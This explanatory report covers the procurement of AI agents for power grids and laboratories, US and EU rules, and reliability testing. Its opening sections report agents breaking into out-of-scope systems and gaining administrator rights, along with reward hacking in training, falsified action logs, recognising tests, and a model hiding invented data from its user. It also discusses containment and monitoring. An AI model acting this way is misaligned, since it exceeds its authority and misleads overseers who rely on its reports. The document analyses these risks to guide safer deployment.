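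In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the missing protections, which are the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, and "could fall" describes a favourable result, but a large reduction is plausible. If an unprotected agent overstepped in 5% of difficult tasks, a hundredfold reduction would bring that to one in 2,000. That rate is excellent for an office assistant, but an agency whose agents handle 10,000 difficult tasks a year would still expect five unauthorised actions.

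The reduction may also not apply to the product a government buys. A supplier of control-room software would probably write its own instructions and connect the model to its own tools. A national laboratory that studies cyberattacks might ask for the hacking filters to be turned off, as AISI did. "Supervised" can also mean anything from a person approving each command to a person reading a weekly log.

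OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. The figures support the role of impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, and an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. But during a severe storm, a grid operator may have no permitted switch settings that clear every overload. It may also have told the agent to keep trying, and it may run agents from several suppliers. The combination that was rare in testing could be fairly common in the conditions for which a utility buys such a system.

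### When the agent already has the keys

The agents in these incidents had to gain access to other people's systems. An agent that operates a substation would have valid credentials from the start, so it could exceed its authority without breaking in, and a security team that watches for intruders might see only a normal account sending normal commands. Much of the older control equipment carries out any correctly formed command, whoever sent it.

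In a robotic laboratory, an agent might have to find a mixture with conductivity above a certain level, using only approved ingredients. If no mixture is good enough, the agent could use a chemical from another team's stock, which could start a fire or make something toxic because nobody had assessed that chemical for the experiment. It could instead change the instrument's calibration so that a poor mixture passes, which would waste research money. If several laboratories share a platform, as the Genesis Mission intends, one agent's workaround could spread to agents in other laboratories, as the agents' discoveries did on the message board.

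Critical infrastructure also leaves much less time to respond. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is reasonable for a computer test and may be adequate for a slow experiment, but it would be too slow for a failure like the Iberian grid collapse, which took under 90 seconds.

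It may also be hard to find out afterwards what an agent did. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though all of these appeared to be small trials of the technique. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs it uses for monitoring. An operator investigating a blackout would need records that the agent could not have changed.

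A strong barrier around the control network would still help against an agent that has no credentials for it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but many control networks are not fully hardened. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Claude Mythos completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in about three of ten attempts, and was reportedly the first frontier model to do so, but cautions that it had not confirmed the figures.

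### Faulty containment or faulty disposition?

One reading of the record is that the testers contained capable agents badly. OpenAI gave many agents the same login to its package store and did not run its monitors on the tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. AISI acknowledges that it gave agents open internet access without live monitoring. On this reading, better barriers and attentive staff would largely solve the problem.

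The other reading is that training made the agents inclined to exceed their authority. OpenAI describes a training task that required an agent to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The agents that noted they were out of scope and continued, and the AISI agents that had a permitted route and left it, also fit this reading.

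Neither reading is enough by itself. Seven models worked under broadly similar conditions at AISI, but one of them took almost all the unsanctioned actions. Loose containment can't explain that difference. Skill may be part of the reason, since weaker models might have tried less because they could do less. OpenAI, however, achieved its hundredfold reduction by changing the instructions and software around the model. How an agent tends to behave therefore seems to depend on its setting, and one that behaves well in the developer's tests may not do so in a control room.

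A buyer who blames only weak containment when an agent exceeds its authority may isolate the agent well but then give it credentials for systems outside that isolation. Blaming only the model's disposition may lead a buyer to wait for a better-behaved model and then relax the barriers, although the next update could change the model's behaviour, or hidden instructions in a document could redirect it. OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers, both of which its safeguards for Astra must cover.

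Choosing an agent that rarely oversteps and putting barriers around it reduces risk more than either measure alone. If an agent attempts something unauthorised in one task in 1,000, and barriers stop 99 attempts in 100, an attempt succeeds in one task in 100,000. The real rate is probably higher, because an agent that oversteps may also look for gaps in the barriers. AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its limits. Similarly, utilities already hire people they trust but don't let any one of them change a protective setting alone.

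## Which rules apply to these purchases, and what do they leave out?

US federal policy already includes some protection against these failures. The main document is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. The memo covers both AI that agencies build and AI that they buy.

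It replaced the Biden administration's equivalent, M-24-10, published as OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found the two similar. Much of the wording is the same, but some of the changes matter for infrastructure.

M-25-21 still appears to be in force. The White House list of OMB memos showed no successor in July 2026. The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI policy in September. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, it adopted a definition of high-impact AI that refers to the memo. On 29 September the President ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026)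 explains that agencies don't have to reissue older documents and the new term covers the same systems for now. A White House adviser has 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which could eventually change which systems the rules cover.

### What counts as high-impact AI

The memo's strictest requirements apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The memo therefore covers even a simple trained model that sheds load when grid frequency falls to a set level, but not a conventional relay that does the same job.

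The memo lists 15 purposes for which it presumes that AI is high-impact. Four of them are relevant to control rooms and laboratories:

- safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, and systems that control traffic or other physical transit;
- movements of robots or industrial equipment that could seriously injure someone;
- the transport, safety, design, development or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents;
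- the design, construction or testing of equipment or public infrastructure that would be a serious danger if it failed.

A system can be high-impact even if a person approves everything it does, but it must be a "principal basis" for a decision or action, and that phrase is open to interpretation. Suppose a federal grid operator buys a tool that recommends switching actions. An official could argue that the tool isn't the principal basis for a decision because an engineer also checks the power flows and uses her own judgement. A colleague could reply that the engineer considered only the three layouts the software had picked from a million. The list of presumed purposes doesn't settle the argument, because it also covers only AI that is a principal basis for a decision or action.

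In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calls this test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, says it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision at all. The problem isn't new, since the 2024 memo used the same phrase.

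The 2024 memo let only the agency's chief AI officer decide that a system on the presumed list wasn't high-impact. The officer needed a documented risk assessment and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under the current memo, "an appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing. Nothing in the memo prevents that official from being the person who wants to buy the system. The agency must still publish a summary, but OMB receives the reasoning only if it asks.

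### The seven practices

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use, or else stop using the AI.

1. Test the AI before deployment.
2. Write an impact assessment and keep it up to date.
3. Monitor the AI's performance and look for harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
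6. Give people affected by a decision a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

These requirements would catch some of the problems in a control room. The impact assessment must include comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the AI, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. It must also describe how the agency will reassess the AI after a significant modification, including a significant change in how the agency uses it. Connecting an advisory tool to the breakers would almost certainly count as a significant modification, so the agency could not properly treat it as routine engineering.

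The practices suit decisions about individuals better than control of a power grid. Someone who is wrongly refused a benefit can appeal, but an appeal wouldn't help a city in a blackout. The assessment must cover effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but the memo doesn't require the agency to work out how a failure could spread, or whether neighbouring agencies use the same model. The 2024 memo came closer by requiring agencies to assess "possible failure modes of the AI and of the broader system". Agencies can still assess these risks voluntarily, since the practices are only a minimum.

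The fail-safe requirement has also become weaker. The 2024 memo made a fail-safe compulsory where people could not intervene immediately in an action with a significant effect on safety. The current memo requires one only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". OMB accepts that an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before anyone can approve it, and AI that sheds load is a good example. But such systems also most need a fallback, so a firm requirement would be most useful for them.

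The memo allows an agency that can't examine the model itself to send test data to the vendor and receive the results. This weakens the testing practice for most purchases, because the vendor runs the test on its own product. The memo also allows the agency to query the AI directly, but for a model inside a controller, that may take more equipment and skill than the agency has.

### Pilots and waivers

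Pilots don't have to follow the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot.

Exempting limited pilots works well for a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, because a small pilot can harm only a few people. Most people would also call a one-week trial of AI load shedding in one control room limited, but a fault during that week could black out a region whose residents have no way to opt out. The 2024 memo exempted AI that an agency was only evaluating for a purchase or testing under controlled conditions, but it did not exempt live pilots.

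A chief AI officer can also waive any of the practices for a particular system. The officer must find, in writing, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For a grid operator or air traffic controller, almost all operations are critical, so the second ground could justify many waivers. However, the officer can't delegate the decision, must renew it every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver or state that it has none. An official who wanted to avoid the practices quickly would probably find it easier to call the system a pilot, or to decide that it isn't high-impact, than to seek a waiver.

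The Department of Homeland Security has gone further, with a revised policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the department's own requirements, including outright prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and has no end date. But a waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the stricter conditions in M-25-21 should still apply to high-impact AI.

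### Research, national security and contractors

Three exclusions, which were also in the 2024 memo, remove most of what the national laboratories do with AI.

The memo does not govern AI that agencies use for basic or applied research, unless the research is meant to develop AI applications for agency use. For example, it doesn't apply when a government laboratory uses AI to search for a better battery electrolyte, but it does apply when the laboratory studies how to build a forecasting model for the Bonneville Power Administration's control room. Federal budget rules list experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes, as a third category. The memo doesn't exempt it, so AI that designs a component for production might be covered if no other exclusion applies.

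The memo also excludes national security systems. Legally, these include systems that form part of a weapon and many that handle classified information, so the exclusion probably covers much of the AI planned for weapons design. OMB notes that other policies govern these systems. Those policies now favour speed too. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo of June 2026 calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies, while directing agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

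The third exclusion comes from a footnote, which takes the memo's definition of "agency" from the Paperwork Reduction Act. That definition leaves out government-owned facilities that contractors operate, "including laboratories engaged in national defense research and production activities". Los Alamos and Oak Ridge are such facilities. The government-staffed National Energy Technology Laboratory is not, although the research exclusion would still cover most of its experiments.

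### Is a laboratory's AI used "on behalf of" the government?

The memo applies to AI "developed, used, or acquired by or on behalf of covered agencies". The Department of Energy is a covered agency, and it pays contractors to do its work. One could therefore reconcile the two provisions by arguing that the footnote only excuses Los Alamos from acting as an agency itself, for example by appointing a chief AI officer, and that the department remains responsible for AI that the laboratory uses on its behalf.

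But if everything a contractor does is on the department's behalf, excluding contractor-operated facilities has very little effect. The federal information security law expressly names systems that a contractor operates for an agency, so M-25-21 could have followed that model to include contractors clearly. The Department of Energy's acquisition rule also treats its laboratory contractors' purchases as something other than federal procurement.

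The memo doesn't define "on behalf of". The argument for coverage seems strongest where AI does the department's own business, such as guarding a site or coordinating an emergency, and weaker for equipment that a contractor buys for its research. This question matters less because the research exclusion would apply even if the laboratories were covered. In that case, the department would have to assess AI that controls a laboratory's ventilation, but not AI that chooses the experiments.

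### How two departments applied the memo

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) relies heavily on staff to report their own high-impact systems. A working group wrote a checklist for identifying these systems, and the chief information officer's staff ask for a completed copy when they review plans to buy information technology. Those reviewers may not see much of what the laboratories' contractors buy. If the owner of a high-impact system can't follow the required practices, the chief AI officer decides whether to grant a waiver and may end the system's use.

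The department's AI governance board meets at least once a year, whereas the 2024 memo required two meetings. Only federal employees can be members. The board may invite laboratories and contractors, which the plan describes as non-governmental, to give advice, but they can't take part in decisions. That avoids a conflict of interest, but the people who know most about automated experiments have no vote. The plan gives no count of high-impact systems and lists no waivers, though it came out six months before the deadline.

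The latest government-wide inventory, for 2025, contains about 3,600 uses of AI. Government Executive (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses across the government and 340 uses of all kinds at the Department of Energy. FedScoop reports that most high-impact uses are at the Department of Veterans Affairs, followed by Justice, Homeland Security and Energy. If "most" means more than half, Veterans Affairs has at least 223, which leaves at most 222 for all other agencies. Energy ranks fourth, so it can have at most a third of those, or 74, which is about 22% of its own uses. The Department of Transportation ranks lower, so it can have at most a quarter, or 55.

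Agencies also reported 110 uses that were on the presumed list but that they had decided were not high-impact, about one for every four they labeled high-impact. Several agencies changed their entries around the April 2026 deadline, and some removed the label, possibly for good reasons. NASA, for example, first identified three possible high-impact uses, assessed them and decided they didn't qualify, and now lists one.

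The totals partly reflect how agencies define research. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425 in a year, mainly because it started listing research it had previously left out. The Department of Energy's count more than quadrupled over the same period, and a similar clarification of which research to list had raised it in 2023. So a large increase in an agency's inventory doesn't necessarily mean it is using much more AI.

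Some uses of AI in infrastructure won't appear in the public inventory at all. The Department of Defense, which includes the Army Corps of Engineers and its dams, doesn't have to list individual uses. The Corps must still follow the seven practices for high-impact AI, but the public can't use the inventory to find out which systems they apply to. Commercial products can also be hard to find. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many of them as a group but requires a separate listing for each high-impact use. An agency won't list a new controller, though, if nobody noticed that it contains an AI model.

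Even a listed system may come with little information. The Department of Energy uses a product from the company Dataminr to report incidents near its sites, including sites of the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. According to the inventory, the department would otherwise have needed a large team to build such a system. FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026) found no information in the inventory on how the department reduces the risks. The department may well be reducing them without publishing the details, but outsiders can't check.

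The Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, has its own purchasing system, but M-25-21 still applies to it because the memo covers the use of AI as well as its purchase. Under the *USDOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), an existing council on new transport technology became the department's AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary.

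Under the Department of Transportation's current policy (2026), oversight "scales with frequency, persistence, and impact of use". Impact is a sensible criterion, but frequency could mislead. An AI system that reroutes aircraft only when a control centre fails might act once in five years, and a mistake on that day could matter more than a thousand small errors in a scheduling tool. Officials applying the policy would have to give impact much more weight than frequency.

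### The rules that bind laboratories and operators

The laboratories and grid operators that M-25-21 does not cover still face many regulations. Most were written for particular hazards and apply whether a person or an AI system plans the work.

| Rules | Where they apply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy worker safety rule | Contractors' work at the department's sites | Identify workplace hazards and control them |
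| Department of Energy nuclear safety rule | The department's more hazardous nuclear facilities | An approved safety analysis; the department's approval for changes that raise the risk or could cause a new kind of accident |
| Federal select-agent rules | Laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins | Registration, vetting of staff, plans for security and biosafety, and approval of certain experiments |
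| Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules | Commercial reactors, including the Tennessee Valley Authority's | A licence, and approval of changes that raise the risk more than minimally |
| Grid reliability standards | The high-voltage network, including federally owned lines | Safe operating limits, certified operators, and controls on access and software changes |

Suppose a laboratory wants software to choose growing conditions for a dangerous bacterium. Under the select-agent rules, the laboratory must register, and the government must vet everyone who can handle the bacterium. If the work involves genetic modification, a biosafety committee will normally review it too. These are serious barriers, and they apply regardless of what M-25-21 excludes.

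The select-agent rules define access by whether an individual can carry, use or manipulate the organism. Software that does this through a robot isn't an individual, so there is nobody to vet except the staff around it. The biosafety committee can set limits on temperature, quantity or permitted changes, but it depends on the software to stay within them. The select-agent rules also rely on a list of known agents, which might not include a new toxin that the software designs.

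Nuclear facilities have a better process for reviewing new technology. Before changing a covered facility, a contractor must consider whether the change could make an accident more likely or create a type of accident that the safety analysis doesn't include. If it could, the contractor needs the Department of Energy's approval. Handing control of a process to a trained model would probably trigger this review, although the reviewers would still have to decide what evidence shows that the model is reliable. The department also runs the Genesis Mission, so it approves the safety of facilities whose work it wants to speed up. An independent board advises on safety at the department's defence nuclear facilities but can't give orders.

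The grid's reliability standards require certified system operators in the control rooms that run the high-voltage network. A program can't hold that certificate, which makes it harder to replace the operators with an agent that acts alone. The standards also require utilities to control who can log in to important systems and to track software changes. But an agent with a valid login could meet these requirements and still exceed the task it was given. The standards don't set a minimum accuracy for a model that advises the operators, and they mostly don't cover the lower-voltage lines that supply individual streets.

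### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates products and those who use them, so it can apply to both private companies and public bodies. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers must manage the risks of these systems throughout their life, design them to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. Operators must assign trained people to oversee them.

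AI that sheds load would probably count as a safety component, since its failure could endanger people. A tool that recommends cheaper switching layouts is harder to classify, and raises a question much like the American one over "principal basis". For most infrastructure systems, developers check their own compliance and don't need an outside assessor. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has delayed them until 2 December 2027. A European grid operator that buys a system before then may therefore need to write similar requirements into the purchase contract.

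The Act also exempts defence and national security, as well as AI developed and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The research exemption is narrower than the American exclusion, because a general-purpose language model that runs a laboratory wasn't developed solely for research. In practice, the difference may be small, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. European laboratories therefore also depend mainly on biosafety and chemical safety rules.

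### Are the research exemptions a gap?

There are good reasons to leave research to those rules. An impact assessment for every search for a better polymer would take time without making anyone safer. Where research is dangerous, specialists in pathogens or plutonium understand the hazard far better than an agency's chief AI officer. Several of the memo's practices, such as appeals, would make little sense for an experiment. Simply deleting the exemption would therefore create a lot of paperwork, much of it about the wrong risks.

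But this division of labour depends on someone else checking the AI, and the hazard rules mostly cover buildings, materials and people. A biosafety committee can judge whether a temperature limit is safe, but it may not be able to tell whether an AI agent will stay within it when no permitted experiment meets the agent's goal. Each safety office also reviews only its own site, so it may be nobody's job to look for faults in software that several laboratories share, as they will on the Genesis Mission's platform. The mission's review of standards for AI-directed robots could partly address these problems if the standards cover the software as well as the robots.

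No well-known accident shows how much this matters, and the hazard rules may be strong enough for most laboratories. The exemption is harder to defend where an AI system can act on dangerous materials or where many sites depend on it, because the exemption depends on the purpose of the work, which is a poor guide to the possible harm. AI that designs a toxic chemical for a research project is exempt from M-25-21, whereas AI that helps an agency decide how to store the same chemical is presumed to be high-impact.

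## What evidence should a buyer demand before switching the system on?

M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it, but doesn't specify how many tests are enough or what a clean result would prove. Statistical methods can answer both questions fairly precisely, but the answers are discouraging for the most dangerous uses.

### Benchmark scores and developers' reports

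A vendor will probably offer the buyer benchmark scores and a risk report from the developer of the underlying AI model. A benchmark score shows how well the model did one kind of task, usually on somebody else's equipment. The benchmark may also leave out something the buyer needs, as PowerAgentBench-SS leaves out voltage limits.

Scores are also averages, which can hide rare but serious errors. Waymo, the robotaxi company, issued a recall over a software fault that could make its cars pass stopped school buses (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, *Assured Autonomy*, 2026). A car with this fault could still have an excellent safety record per mile, because it seldom meets a stopped school bus.

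OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks, as Californian and EU law define them, from the company's most capable models. A developer's report of this kind may help a buyer judge whether the model could assist a cyberattack, but it won't show whether the model reads the buyer's network diagrams correctly, because OpenAI has never seen them. It also doesn't cover the instructions and tools that the supplier adds.

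### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of the situations it meets. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a buyer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands therefore takes 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the buyer needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

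IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels for such claims. Level 4 is the strictest. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the level limits the chance of failure each time the function is needed. For a function that works continuously, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. The table applies the 3/n rule to the weakest performance that each level allows.

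| Integrity level | Failures per demand, below | Clean trials needed | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Showing that a continuous function meets Level 3 takes 30 million hours of testing. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take 114 years to appear, on average.

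Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If an observer with no prior knowledge of a program sees it run for a time t without failing, the observer should put the chance that it will run for a further time s without failing at t/(t + s). After one year without failure, the chance of a second is 50%, and the chance of nine more is 10%.

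An observer with good reason to trust the program can expect more. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who tests for 1,000 hours can conclude that the program will probably run for a million hours only if they more or less believed it from the start. A vendor's past successes don't justify such a strong belief either. If all eight of its earlier products met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the ninth will do so is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, which is far too low for a system that could black out a region.

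None of this shows that the software is dangerous. A program that has run for a year without failing may well run for another 3,000, but the buyer can't know that from the test.

### What simulation can add

The one exception Butler and Finelli found is a system that makes few decisions in real life and that a computer can test quickly. Such a system may be able to reach a demanding target, which matters for grid advice and for laboratories. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that decides ten times a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their flight target, while one that decides once a month would need 16 days.

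Suppose an agent recommends ten switching plans a day. Collecting 3,000 live cases would take 300 days. If a simulated case takes six minutes, one computer can run 3,000 in under two weeks. A hundred computers could run 300,000 in the same time, enough to support a claim of one failure in 100,000. So a public agency can afford the testing needed to support a fairly strong statistical claim about an agent that only gives advice.

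With numbers that large, the weak point is the quality of the tests rather than how many there are. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but testers still had to decide whether to trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the person or program that marks each answer right or wrong. If the simulator can't represent a voltage collapse, 300,000 clean trials are no better than 3,000 at ruling one out. The cases must also differ in ways that matter, because 3,000 small variations on one mild afternoon amount to little more than a single case.

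Many vendors will instead point to how they built the product, and IEC 61508 recommends stricter development practices for higher levels. These practices are sensible, but Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still hadn't agreed what following them allowed a developer to claim about reliability. A buyer may therefore learn more from a level 3 certificate about the development process than about how often the product fails.

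If the evidence can't support the target, they argued, the options are to accept limited confidence, leave the system off, or openly set a lower target. Lowering the target is a political decision about acceptable risk, and an engineer shouldn't make it quietly by overstating what a test shows.

### Why the calculation is weaker for AI

The 3/n rule assumes that future situations will resemble the tested ones, that the system stays the same, and that nobody is trying to make it fail. Conventional software sometimes meets these assumptions, but AI systems often don't.

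**Changed inputs.** Suppose an agent never makes a mistake in normal weather but gives a bad plan 20% of the time in an extreme heatwave, and such heatwaves make up 0.1% of the test cases. Its overall failure rate is one in 5,000, so it has a 55% chance of passing 3,000 tests without an error. In a two-week heatwave, at ten plans a day, it would produce about 28 bad ones.

A buyer should ask for separate results for each kind of difficult condition, with enough cases of each. Al-Refai and colleagues also recommend a practice from vehicle safety, in which the developer defines the conditions the system is fit for, called its operational design domain. The system then has to detect when conditions fall outside that domain and hand over to a fallback, which works only if someone tests the detection too.

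A model's clean record is evidence only about the version that was running, not about later updates. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and that nobody can be sure it hasn't until the repaired program has run for a long time.

A buyer should ask how long skilled testers tried to subvert the agent, what access they had and what they achieved. Testing on a random sample of maintenance documents can't replace this evidence. The sample may contain no hidden instructions to the agent, in which case 3,000 trials without a failure would reveal nothing about such an attack. An attacker will search for a wording that works and needs only one. Tests by skilled attackers can't give a failure rate, because the rate depends on who attacks and how hard they try.

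A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of its tests and is careful only in those. Only 300 of 3,000 failure-free trials would then be evidence of how it behaves in service, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, none of the trials are evidence of how it behaves in service. OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

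A tester also shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that one model had left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* adds that the reports don't indicate how common such behaviour is. A buyer should mark tests using the records of the simulator and the other software.

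### A safety case for a switching adviser

No single test can show that a system is safe enough to switch on, so a buyer has to combine several kinds of evidence. A safety case is a way to do this openly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context is part of the claim, so a case for one grid doesn't carry over to another.

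A fictional grid operator wants an agent that recommends switching plans for the next few hours. The operator might begin with this claim:

*On our network, with demand and temperature inside the tested range, version 4.2 of the agent will show operators a dangerous plan no more than once in 50,000 plans. It cannot send commands.*

A plan counts as dangerous here if it would break a voltage limit or the N − 1 rule at any stage. At ten plans a day, the target allows one dangerous plan about every 14 years. The operator would have to defend that figure, preferably by comparing it with how often its engineers' own plans are dangerous.

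**Hazards.** The next step is to work out how the agent could contribute to harm. One widely used method, STPA, developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines each control action in turn. Staff ask what happens if someone takes the action when it is unsafe, fails to take it when it is needed, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon. The order of switching is easy to overlook. Even if the final layout is safe, opening one line before closing another could overload a third for several minutes, so the operator has to check every intermediate step of a plan as well as the result.

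The operator argues that the agent rarely produces a dangerous plan and that conventional power-flow software catches nearly all of those it does produce. Independent testers run 3,000 varied cases and find no dangerous plan, so the rate is probably below one in 1,000. They also give the power-flow software 300 dangerous plans, and it rejects them all, so it probably misses fewer than one in 100. The operator multiplies the two rates to get one undetected dangerous plan in 100,000 cases, well within the target.

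But the multiplication assumes that the agent and the check fail independently. If both use the same database, a wrong line limit could produce a dangerous plan and also get it approved. Suppose 10% of dangerous plans arise in this way. The check always misses those, and misses 1% of the rest, so the rate becomes

0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00011

This rate is about one in 9,200, or one dangerous plan every two and a half years. The case fails by a wide margin even though every test was clean. If the operator cuts the shared portion from 10% to 1% by giving the checking software its own measurements, the rate falls to almost exactly one in 50,000.

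That 1% is the least well-supported number in the case. The agent produced no dangerous plans in testing, so the testers have no examples whose causes they could count. They can corrupt the data on purpose and see which errors get past both programs, but they have to rely partly on judgement to estimate how often such errors will occur. Building the two programs separately doesn't remove the problem, because the same cases may be hard for both.

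A defeater is a fact that would make the argument fail. The operator should list the defeaters before testing begins, when nobody yet has a result to defend.

| Hazard | Evidence offered | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan overloads a line or breaks a voltage limit | 3,000 varied simulated cases; a separate power-flow check of every step | The simulator disagrees with records of real disturbances; the agent and the check share false data |
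| The agent misses a danger | Tests on known dangerous outages; existing alarms and studies stay in place | Staff stop doing the existing studies |
| A document redirects the agent | Skilled testers plant instructions in every source it reads | One planted instruction works; someone connects a new source |
| Operators accept a bad plan | Simulator sessions with bad plans mixed in among good ones | Operators accept more of them after six months' use |
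| The agent acts by itself | An inspection of every account and permission it holds | It can write to the switching system or the database of line limits |

The calculation assumes that control-room staff catch no bad plans. The operator could measure how many they catch by mixing bad plans into training sessions. If experienced staff rejected 45 out of 50, they would provide useful protection, but the same staff might do much worse at four in the morning. If the agent ever gained authority to act, a runtime safety monitor would support a stronger safety argument than staff checks. This is a simple, separately checked mechanism that blocks unsafe actions.

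### Who should do the testing

A vendor that tests its own product chooses the cases, marks the answers and benefits from a good score. An independent team should choose at least some of the cases and keep them secret, because a developer who has seen the tests can tune the system to pass them. The team should also test the assembled product with the tools and permissions it will have in use.

California is trying to build this kind of expertise. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that the state's governor signed two laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. But an auditor who understands language models may not know much about protective relays, so a grid operator would probably need a team that knows both. It should also ask who pays the evaluators, because a firm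 that depends on repeat business from a vendor has a reason to be lenient.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the system runs on live data, and people record its outputs but don't act on them. The switching agent would receive the same measurements as the control room and produce a plan each time. Operators would work as usual without seeing its plans, and engineers would later simulate both the agent's plan and the one the operators used.

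Running the agent on live data without using its plans exposes problems that a clean simulator hides, such as stuck sensors, mislabelled lines and late measurements. It also gives the operator an error rate for its current method, which is needed to tell whether the agent is an improvement. The agent may be less likely to recognise a test that uses live data, although one that follows events closely could detect that nobody uses its plans.

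A year of shadow operation includes only one summer. If a severe heatwave comes about once in ten years, the operator would have to wait 28 years to be 95% sure of seeing one, so it also has to test the system on simulated heatwaves and replays of past emergencies. Shadow operation also provides little evidence about systems that rarely act. If automatic load shedding is needed twice a year, collecting 3,000 cases would take 1,500 years.

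Shadow operation can't show how operators will respond to the system's plans, because they never see them. A sensible next stage is to show the plans to a few operators while others plan independently, and compare the results.

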